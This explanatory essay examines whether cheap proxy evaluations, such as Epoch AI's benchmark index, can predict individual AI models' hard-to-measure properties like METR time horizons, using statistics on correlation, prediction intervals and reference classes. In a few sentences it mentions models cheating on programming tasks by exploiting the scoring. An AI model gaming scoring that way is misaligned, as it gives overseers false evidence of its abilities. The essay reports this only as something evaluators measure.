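# Whether cheap proxy evaluations can predict hard-to-measure properties of individual AI models

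## Proxies, targets and the claims made from them

Many of the properties people most want to know about an AI model are slow, costly or dangerous to measure, so evaluators estimate them from a cheaper test whose scores have tracked the property in earlier models. In the spring of 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published its new model Claude Opus 4.7's score on an index that pools many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). A statistical consultant used that score in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* to predict that Opus 4.7 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 18.8 hours. METR, the Berkeley research group whose test measures that quantity, had not published a result for the model. In May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed Opus 4.7 among the recent models without one.

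The index is a proxy evaluation, or proxy, which is a cheap test used to estimate a property it does not measure directly. That hard-to-measure property is the target property, or target, in this case the ability to finish long software tasks. Evaluators check the proxy against the criterion measurement, which is the best available direct measurement of the target. For Opus 4.7, the criterion measurement is METR's "time horizon". METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

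A criterion measurement can also differ greatly from the target. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so the test could not have shown whether 18.8 hours was right. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents had a success rate of 46% on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with time horizons estimated from the index and found the estimates 33 times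 too long at 80% success. That multiple depends on Naam's own adjustments to OpenAI's numbers, but a gap that large would come mostly from the difference between criterion and target, and improving the index would not close it.

### Why targets are hard to measure

Capabilities are usually hard to measure because testing them takes money and time. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs, then checks for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of budget. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Longer tasks cost more. MirrorCode, a benchmark described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), lets models work for weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents in another METR test could spend up to $10,000 per run. The index costs very little by comparison. Epoch AI, the research organisation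 that maintains the public version, needs only four benchmark results to place a model on it, and often uses scores that others have already reported.

A propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do. For example, a model that can cheat on a programming task by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem might do so in only one run out of fifty, so measuring the rate requires many runs. Somebody also has to recognise the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models and keyword searches, and then several people review them.

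Measuring a model's effects on people requires human subjects, and sometimes the experiment would be dangerous. For example, researchers cannot let novices make a pathogen to find out how much a model helps them. Studying conversations with distressed teenagers raises a similar difficulty. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of mental-health scenarios for American adolescents and used a language model to grade the replies. The grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. The grades describe the quality of the replies. They do not show whether any teenager came to harm, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that they do.

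Failure rates after release are often hard to measure because failures are so rare. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts. Yu and colleagues combined that figure with an estimate that such requests make up 5 in every 10,000 real queries. Multiplying the 2.2% of failures by that share gives about one unsafe answer per 100,000 queries, so an evaluator would have to read around a million ordinary conversations to find about ten. Even this estimate assumes that real users phrase their requests like the benchmark's prompts.

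### Correlation, regression and held-out tests

Suppose evaluators have given six models a cheap quiz and also paid for each to attempt a set of week-long projects. The figures are invented.

| Model | Proxy: quiz score | Target: projects finished (%) | Line fitted to A–E | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 11 | 8.4 | +2.6 |
| B | 30 | 16 | 17.6 | −1.6 |
| C | 40 | 24 | 26.8 | −2.8 |
| D | 50 | 36 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
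| E | 60 | 47 | 45.2 | +1.8 |
| F | 70 | 46 | 54.4 | −8.4 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation multiplies each model's distance from the average quiz score by its distance from the average project score, then adds up the six products to get 1,400. Dividing this by the largest total that two columns with this much spread could have produced, about 1,433, gives a correlation of 0.98. When the points are models, this is called a population correlation, because it describes the set of six. Rank correlation uses each model's position in the order instead of its score. It is 0.94 here because the top two models, E and F, swap places between the quiz and the project.

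A regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For A through E, the line is projects finished = 0.92 × quiz score − 10. A model's residual is its actual value minus the value on the line. R squared is the share of the variation in the target that the line accounts for, calculated as one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared distances from the target's average. For A through E it is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

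The five models used to fit the line are the calibration models. F is a held-out model, excluded from the fit to test the line's predictions fairly. The line predicted that F would finish 54.4% of the projects, but it finished 46%. That error is three times the largest residual among the calibration models. The R squared of 0.98 was no guide to this error, because the line was chosen to fit those five models. Testing on a held-out model is much closer to predicting a newly released one. The R squared above 0.99 reported with the forecast for Opus 4.7 also describes only the fit to models already on the chart. It was calculated on the logarithm of the time horizon, where a residual is a multiplying factor, so a point that looks only slightly off the line can be off by hours.

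### Four claims from one correlation

People use a correlation like this one to support quite different claims. The least demanding is that the field is progressing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score became 90% faster in April 2024, and treats a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon that October as consistent with it. The two numbers are not very close, but they don't need to be for a claim about direction, since errors on single models tend to cancel as long as the relationship holds on average.

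The closer two models are, the more accurate a proxy must be to rank them. Epoch AI used its index to forecast time horizons of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. The forecast had an R squared of 0.92, but when METR had tested both models, GPT-5.2 led, at roughly six hours by Lee's account. Sometimes the proxy cannot separate two models at all. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely.

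Another kind of claim gives an approximate value for a particular model, such as a time horizon of 18.8 hours. This requires the average relationship to hold and to apply to one new model, allowing for the scatter of individual models around the line. Uncertainty in the proxy adds to that scatter. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro spans nearly six points, so by that rule the index score alone leaves its time horizon uncertain by more than a factor of two. Noise in the target measurement also makes such claims hard to check afterwards. The same forecast gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 2.6 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The forecast was almost half below the central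 estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes but still inside the interval.

The last claim is that a model lies below a safety threshold, so nobody needs to run the expensive test or add safeguards. A small error can reverse this conclusion, and wrongly clearing a model and wrongly flagging one are not equally serious. If E is held out instead of F in the invented table, the line fitted to the other five models predicts 40 for E, whose true value is 47. Evaluators who had set the safety threshold at 45 would have wrongly cleared E.

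The claims about a value and about a threshold are individual predictions, which are statements about one model's target value inferred from its proxy score. They need the most evidence, including a prediction interval, which is the range in which a new model's value should fall with a stated probability. The evidence needed also depends on who will use the evaluation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports an existing division of evaluations by purpose: helping developers improve a model, buyers select one, operators and regulators judge its readiness, and researchers understand it. A ranking is often enough for a buyer but usually not for a regulator. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

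Salaudeen and colleagues give the general rule that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. In their example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A prediction about an individual model requires both this kind of inference, from one property to another, and a second inference, from the models already measured to the model in question.

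### Kinds of validity, and how often anyone checks

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given reading of a test score. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, of which four matter most for proxies:

- Content validity: the test covers the relevant parts of the property.
- Convergent validity: its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property.
- Discriminant validity: its scores agree less with tests of properties that ought to be different.
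- Predictive validity: its scores forecast the later outcome that people care about.

A cheap proxy often has low content validity by design. For example, a quiz used to predict how a model handles week-long projects contains no such projects. The case for a proxy therefore rests mostly on predictive validity. Agreement with other cheap tests is a weak substitute, because those tests may share the same fault. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way, so a new one can only be compared with others that might themselves be invalid.

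Their own study compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. This failure of discriminant validity matters because developers often report the score as their only evidence on bias when they release a commercial model. General ability, the shared component behind many test scores, makes these correlations even harder to interpret.

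Benchmark papers rarely include the evidence that would reveal such problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count. While 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of its kind, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The second comparison is the closest thing in the review to checking a proxy against a criterion. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about those.

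Safety benchmarks are no better. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for known risks, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. Their description of the benchmarks as a proxy of a proxy does not depend on the counts: an idea such as "harm" is turned into a set of prompts, and the responses are turned into a number. Halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm users experience, because hardly anyone has established how the two are related. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) add in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that scores can keep improving under optimisation while the property they are meant to measure stays uncertain. Yu and colleagues found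 few attempts at calibration. One was MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark that ties its fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

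## What a correlation across models says about one model

Even a proxy that correlates strongly with a good criterion measurement can be badly wrong about one model. When both quantities are normally distributed, the correlation alone determines what share of the uncertainty about the target remains once evaluators know the proxy score. At a correlation of 0.9, almost half remains.

### How much uncertainty is left

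The standard deviation measures uncertainty here by describing how spread out a set of values is. In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% lie within two.

Let x be a model's proxy score and y its target value, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its own average. On this scale the slope of the regression line equals the correlation, r. A model's target value is therefore the line's prediction plus a residual, e:

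y = r × x + e

The residual has no correlation with the proxy, so the variances of the two parts (their squared standard deviations) add up to the variance of y. That total is 1 on this scale, and the variance of r × x is r². The residual must have a variance of 1 − r², and so a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). In the target's own units:

remaining standard deviation = original standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

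A second formula, 1 − arccos(r)/π, gives the chance that a model falls on the same side of the average on both measures.

| Correlation (r) | Share of variance the proxy accounts for (r²) | Standard deviation remaining | Chance of guessing the right side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% | 95% |

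The second formula comes from geometry. If we divide each residual by the residuals' standard deviation and plot the result against the proxy score, the models form a circular cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre separates models that are above average on the proxy from those below, and another does the same for the target. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). Models in the two wedges between the lines are above average on one measure and below average on the other, and these wedges cover a fraction arccos(r)/π of the circle.

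For a straight-line fit, R squared equals r², which can make a proxy look better than it is at predicting single values. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variance, but prediction errors are in the units of the standard deviation, and 44% of that remains. Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated that halving the standard deviation requires a correlation of 0.866 and cutting it to a tenth requires 0.995. Even predicting whether a case falls above or below the average with 95% accuracy requires a correlation of about 0.99.

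The same percentages apply to guessing which of two randomly chosen models has the higher target value. Epoch AI's forecast of time horizons had an R squared of 0.92, or a correlation of about 0.96, which would put about 91% of random pairs in the right order. The forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were close together, and the chance of ranking such a pair correctly is much nearer to 50%, so the reversal that METR later found was not very surprising.

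A high correlation can also come from including very weak models. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and its correlation with the proxy is 0.9. The residual standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the proxy's prediction errors, is then 4.4 points. Among the leading models alone, the target's standard deviation might be only 5 points. If the residuals there are as large as elsewhere, the correlation within that group is 0.49. The correlation is lower because the leading models differ less from one another, even though the proxy predicts their scores as accurately as before.

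Psychologists have reached similar results for people. Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, divided a normally distributed population into tenths on each of two measures. At a correlation of 0.9, a person lands in the same tenth on both only 36% of the time on average. The figure is 69% for people in the top or bottom tenth and 22% for those in the middle two tenths.

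Coarser predictions are more often right. In *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, Mõttus (2022) sorted people into low, medium and high thirds by score. When the same people take a good personality questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlate at about 0.9. At that correlation, 74% of people stay in the same third. The figure is 80% for high and low scorers, and fewer than 1% of them move to the opposite third. It is 62% for medium scorers, because they can move in either direction. At a correlation of 0.5, only 49% of people stay in the same third, compared with 33% for random guessing.

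### Trusting only extreme scores

The 86% in the table is an average over models with very different proxy scores. At a correlation of 0.9, a model that scores 0.2 standard deviations above average on the proxy has a 66% chance of being above average on the target, while a model that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average has a 99.9% chance.

Kennaway used this to devise a screening rule. Evaluators decide how reliable an answer they need, trust the proxy only for scores far enough from the average to reach that reliability, and measure the target directly for all other models. For 95% reliability, the cut-off is 1.645 × √(1 − r²)/r standard deviations from the average, or about 0.8 when the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, about 42.6% of models lie beyond the cut-off in either direction, and the remaining 57.4% still need direct measurement.

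Every model takes the proxy and 42.6% then skip the direct test, so screening saves money if the direct test costs more than about 2.3 times as much as the proxy. For many AI evaluations, the ratio is far higher. But even a free proxy would save only 42.6% of the direct-testing cost. This maximum saving drops quickly as the correlation falls, from 81.5% at 0.99 to 21.7% at 0.8 and 0.4% at 0.5.

These figures apply when the dividing line is the average. A safety threshold can be higher or lower, and the range of scores that need direct testing moves with it.

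### Predicting the average and predicting one model

The calculations so far assume the regression line is known exactly, but evaluators estimate it from a handful of calibration models, which adds uncertainty. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, contrast the prediction interval, which bounds the value for one new case, with the confidence interval, which bounds a fixed feature of the population, such as the average target value of all models with a certain proxy score.

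For a line fitted to n calibration models, the 95% prediction interval for a new model with proxy score x is:

predicted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here x̄ is the calibration models' average proxy score, S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄, and s is the residual standard deviation estimated from the same models. The multiplier t is close to 2 for large samples and grows as n gets smaller, to allow for error in estimating s. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from x̄. Leaving out the 1 gives the confidence interval for the average value among models with proxy score x.

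In an example with 14 calibration models, the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.9, and the target has an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The residual standard deviation is 4.4 points by the earlier formula, or 4.5 after the usual correction for fitting a line to a small sample, and t is 2.18.

| New model's proxy score | Predicted target value | Uncertainty about the average of such models | Uncertainty about this model |
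|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | ±2.6 | ±10.2 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 68 | ±6.1 | ±11.6 |

For models with an average proxy score, evaluators know the average target value to within 2.6 points, but the next such model could be anywhere from about 40 to 60, a prediction interval of ±10.2 points. Adding calibration models would shrink the 2.6 towards zero, but the prediction interval would never fall below about ±8.5 points, because individual models would still vary. The proxy is still useful, since the interval would be about ±22 points without it.

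The formula gives a prediction interval of 54.4 ± 12 for the invented model F. The interval is wide because t is 3.18 with only five calibration models, and because F's quiz score was higher than any of theirs. F's result of 46 lies inside it. An error of that size was quite likely from the start, although the R squared of 0.98 made it look like a failure of the proxy.

Small samples also make the correlation uncertain. Kennaway calculates that if the observed correlation in a sample of 20 is 0.9, we can be 95% confident only that the true correlation is at least 0.8. With 14 models, the bound is just over 0.75. The prediction interval accounts for this uncertainty through its t value, but percentages such as the 86% chance of correctly predicting whether a model is above or below average do not.

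### Whether group statistics apply to individuals

Some critics have concluded that predictions of this kind are useless for individuals, but Imrey and Dawid found that one calculation behind this conclusion misuses a formula. The calculation concerned questionnaires that estimate an offender's risk of further violence. For people in one score band, Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group's rate of reoffending and one of 3% to 91% for an individual's risk. They got the second interval from the formula behind the first, which is for estimating a proportion from a sample.

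The error is easier to see in a card game that Hart and colleagues used as an illustration, where a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They calculated a 95% interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But that interval describes neither the chance of winning, which is 75% on every deal, nor the outcome, which is either a win or a loss.

The psychologist James Lamiell has a more basic objection, which better arithmetic would not resolve. He holds that a statistic defined for a group gives knowledge about the group but not about any individual in it, an argument Lundh (2025) sets out in a *Book review* of Lamiell's 2019 book on the misuse of statistics. If about 85% of patients improve on penicillin, a doctor may be well advised to prescribe it, but cannot claim to know that a particular patient has an 85% chance of improving.

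Lamiell came to this view after students asked what a correlation of 0.3 between a personality test and behaviour meant for a person. The r² of 0.09 does not mean that 9% of people behave consistently, or that each person does so 9% of the time. It describes differences between people, and one person alone has none. (Nor does it describe what happens within one individual over time, which for AI models is a separate problem.)

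Lamiell thinks clinicians are right to resist treatment guidelines based on trials. Lundh replies that, by that reasoning, they might as well offer exorcism or homeopathy. He agrees that nobody can know whether a particular patient will benefit, but thinks group evidence still bears on how to treat that patient.

Grove and Meehl (1996) make a similar argument in defending statistical prediction in psychology. Suppose a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one live round and the other five. The choice of gun clearly matters, even though the prisoner will play only once and will either live or die.

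The revolver example is a reply to Lamiell about what to do, but not about what anyone knows. The question of knowledge is also easier for AI models than for patients, because the property being predicted is often itself a rate. For example, the share of week-long projects that a model finishes is a fact about that one model, and evaluators could measure it by running the model enough times. A 95% prediction interval for that share is a claim about a definite number, and it can be false. The 95% describes the method, because about 95% of such intervals will contain the true value if the new models come from the same population as the calibration models.

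A weak proxy is more useful when it informs many decisions. Mõttus gives the example of conscientiousness, which correlates at about 0.25 with job performance. Hiring from the most conscientious third of applicants raises the chance of getting a top-third performer from 33.3% to 43.6%. Most of the people hired will still not be top performers, and the employer will turn away 56.4% of the applicants who would have been. But an employer who hires hundreds of people can still benefit a lot. Kennaway compares those who use tests this way to a casino, which doesn't care about the outcome of any particular bet.

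A developer using a proxy to choose which of several hundred checkpoints (versions saved during training) to test further can tolerate some wrong choices if the proxy is right often enough overall. A regulator ruling on a single model may have no later decisions to make up for a wrong one, but still has to decide somehow. Grove and Meehl point out that the usual alternative to a formula is expert judgement, and that experts seldom record how often they are right.

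### The choice of reference class

The revolver example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the number of live rounds determines the odds. A new AI model belongs to many groups at once, and each may lead to a different prediction. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Grove and Meehl accept that it is real.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines when a group's frequency can be used as the risk of one member. The main condition is exchangeability, the assumption that the new case is another draw from the same population. The cases can differ, as long as the person making the prediction has no information that distinguishes them. For example, students differ in ability, but someone who knows nothing about any of them can reasonably use the overall failure rate as each one's chance of failing. If that person learns that one student, Karl,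 is particularly bright, they can no longer use the overall rate for him.

Sometimes more than one group qualifies. Karl's risk of failing Statistics could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail Statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ. Similarly, evaluators can predict a model's performance on week-long projects from its own results on other expensive tests, or from the project results of other models with the same proxy score.

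The choice of comparison models can change the prediction. Suppose that six of the 14 calibration models are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate larger models, and that these six fall 4 points below the line on average while the other eight average 3 points above it. For a new distilled model with an average proxy score, the prediction is 50 points based on all 14 models and 46 based on the distilled models alone.

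Narrow groups are small, so the narrowest one available may not be the best to use. Dawid's example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits and diet, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people, until only Sam remains. With AI models this happens almost at once. The multiplier t in the prediction interval rises from 2.18 for 14 calibration models to 2.78 for six and 12.7 for three.

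A good overall record does not settle which group to use. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. (This sense of the word is unrelated to calibration models.) Dawid imagines a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain in a place where it rains only on odd-numbered days, and on all of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, but not within the odd-numbered or even-numbered days. Similarly, a proxy's 95% intervals could contain 95% of all new models' results but miss far more often for distilled models. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) criticises people who interpret algorithmic risk scores for checking calibration within certain groups, then assuming without argument that those groups are the right ones for drawing conclusions about an individual.

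Dawid doubts that an individual has a single true risk, but does not recommend giving up on individual predictions. He suggests basing forecasts on a few deliberately chosen characteristics and testing those forecasts against what happens. Such forecasts leave out some detail about the individual but are more likely to be reliable. For AI models, evaluators would name the comparison group before anyone sees the new model's score, and publish how earlier predictions for that group turned out. With 14 calibration models, they could check perhaps one or two groupings this way.

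## When a relationship found across models applies to a new one

A prediction interval for a new model relies on the model being exchangeable with those in the comparison group, even when the group was named in advance. Developers have good reason to break that assumption, because they build frontier models to do things that earlier models could not.

### Models trained in a new way

The prediction will be wrong if a new training method doesn't change the proxy and the target in the usual proportion. Suppose training a model on thousands of questions like those in the invented quiz raises its quiz score by 20 points but doesn't help it finish any more week-long projects. The line fitted to models A to E would raise the predicted share of finished projects by 18.4 percentage points, even though the actual share hadn't changed.

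*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. It estimates a model's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from its accuracy on factual questions. The study uses 93 open models, whose sizes are public, and predicts each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of two. But the study predicted about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. It links the Nemotron error to NVIDIA's heavy use of human feedback in the last stage of training, and the Scout error to training that probably made the model decline many questions. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact. The accuracy score alone can't distinguish Nemotron from a model seven times its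 size.

Evaluators who knew about Nemotron's training would have had reason to distrust the estimate, but they would not have known how much to correct it. To work that out, they would need several other models with the same kind of training, which don't exist yet when the training method is new.

A realistic test of exchangeability is to predict each model's scores from older models only. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did this for 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1. For each new model, they fitted a statistical model to the public benchmark scores of earlier releases, gave it a few of the new model's scores, and used it to predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

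Part of that improvement comes from counting the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If ten of a model's 25 known scores were revealed, the median error would be only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. This barely affects the figure of 9.2, so it is the most reliable of the three. The targets were also ordinary benchmark scores, which are probably easier to predict from other benchmarks than performance on week-long projects is.

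### Scores outside the calibrated range

A new frontier model often has a higher proxy score than any earlier model, so evaluators have to extrapolate. The prediction interval allows for error in the slope of a straight line, but not for a relationship that bends. In the invented example, a perfect quiz score of 100 predicts that a model will finish 82% of the projects. A model that barely reaches 100 gets the same prediction as one that would find a much harder quiz easy.

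Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, measured how much extrapolating worsens predictions when the proxy is a small part of the target. They predicted a model's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its questions. Their method uses the results of 30 earlier models to pick the most informative questions and fit a regression. They first tested it on models similar to those 30. Then they used 30 models from the weaker half of all models and tested the method on the strongest 30%.

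| Method | Typical error, similar models | Typical error, stronger models | Rank correlation, similar models | Rank correlation, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions and regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Plain average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, in points. The more sophisticated method was clearly better on similar models but much worse on stronger ones. A likely reason is that questions that separate weak models well are often too easy to separate strong ones. Strong models also differ less from one another, which can lower a correlation by itself, but the random questions kept almost all of their correlation. Choosing the 30 from the weakest 70% of models, which removed the gap between the two groups, still gave an error of 8.6 points.

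One correction that did work predicts the new model's answers from those of earlier models, tests the new model on a random sample of the questions, and shifts the estimate by the average difference between the real and predicted answers. This reduced the error on stronger models to 3.6 points. It works because the sampled questions come from the target. If the proxy contained none of the target, evaluators could make the same correction only by running some of the expensive tasks on the new model.

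Extrapolation can also look more successful than it is. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) used five benchmarks to predict models' scores on many others. In one test on Epoch AI's data, Smola fitted the relationships to 119 models released before January 2025 and predicted the scores of 158 later ones. R squared was 0.64, compared with 0.41 when Smola split the same models at random, which makes newer models seem easier to predict.

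R squared compares a model's prediction errors with the errors from always predicting an average, and here that average came from the older models. The newer models scored far higher, so almost any high prediction would have beaten it. When Smola used the newer models' average instead, R squared fell to −0.96, which means the total squared error was nearly twice what it would have been if every new model had been predicted to score that average. The five benchmarks could predict that the new models would be better than the old ones, but not how the new models would compare with each other.

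### Models of similar strength

Range restriction is the statisticians' term for the drop in correlation among models of similar strength, such as the earlier fall from 0.9 to 0.49 among the leading models. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of the proxy in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation across all models. If the line and the scatter around it are the same in both, the correlation in the narrower group is:

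r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The term 1 − r² under the square root is the variance of the scatter, which stays the same. The other term, r² × u², is the variance in the target that the proxy still accounts for, and it shrinks as the models' proxy scores become more alike.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, and the frontier models' proxy scores have a third of the full spread. The range-restriction formula then gives a correlation among frontier models of 0.3 / √(0.19 + 0.09), or about 0.57. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance of putting two random models in the right order falls from 86% across all models to 69% among frontier models. A developer choosing between frontier models therefore needs the correlation among those models, or the typical prediction error in points.

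The formula assumes that the proxy score alone determines which models are in the group. Groups formed in other ways can have even lower correlations. Kennaway constructed subgroups showing that an overall correlation of 0.9 can fall to 0.5 in a subgroup with 40% of the cases and to −0.14 in one with 20%. These subgroups are deliberately unfavourable, but a group such as "reasoning models from Chinese developers" is not a random sample either.

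### Related models count for less

The formula for the prediction interval treats every calibration model as separate evidence. But developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and often base weights (the parameters from the first and largest stage of training). If one member of a family lies above the line, the others probably do too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the size estimates for Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B were about 3.5 to 4.2 times too high, while those for a cluster of small Qwen models were only 30% to 40% of the true sizes.

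Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost in this way. If n models come in families of m, and the residuals of models in the same family have a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Twenty models in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, are equivalent to 20 / 2.8, or about seven, unrelated models. The uncertainty about an average is then 1.7 times as large as it would be with 20 unrelated models. Adding more models to the same five families would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 5 / 0.6, or about eight.

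The formula is exact for averages when the families are the same size. For a regression line it is only a rough guide, because the loss also depends on how the proxy scores vary within and between families. A family that includes both weak and strong models can still provide good evidence about the slope.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

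Some of this agreement occurs because models in general tend to choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess agreement was still 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing differed most. The 703 pairs were not independent, because each model appears in 37 of them, so Tieman and Markou resampled models instead of pairs to calculate the uncertainty. Evaluators with several models per developer can resample whole families for the same reason.

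The correlations can be much higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is expected even among excellent forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect people too, so the gap suggests that the three models make similar forecasts. Together, these studies make it hard to assume that ρ is zero, even for models from different developers. None of them measures ρ directly, though, because ρ concerns residuals around a line relating a proxy to a target.

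When evaluators predict one model at a time, the held-out model's relatives stay in the fit, so the problem remains. In leave-one-family-out testing, evaluators remove a whole family, fit the line to the remaining models, predict every member of the missing family, and repeat this for each family. Smola ran this test on 11 tables of benchmark scores, and the predictions were worse than in ordinary held-out tests on eight of them. On a set of HELM results, R squared fell from 0.72 to 0.38. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Accuracy also varied by family. In a collection of text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, R squared was 0.32 for one developer's models and 0.87 for another's.

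Bowyer and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they held out model families. The typical error stayed at 1.9 points, and the rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.91. In their setting, predicting stronger models was far harder than predicting models from an unfamiliar developer.

Any such test depends on knowing which models are related. Smola identified families by model name, so the fit still included some relatives whose names didn't show the connection. Names can also give no hint that models from different companies are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

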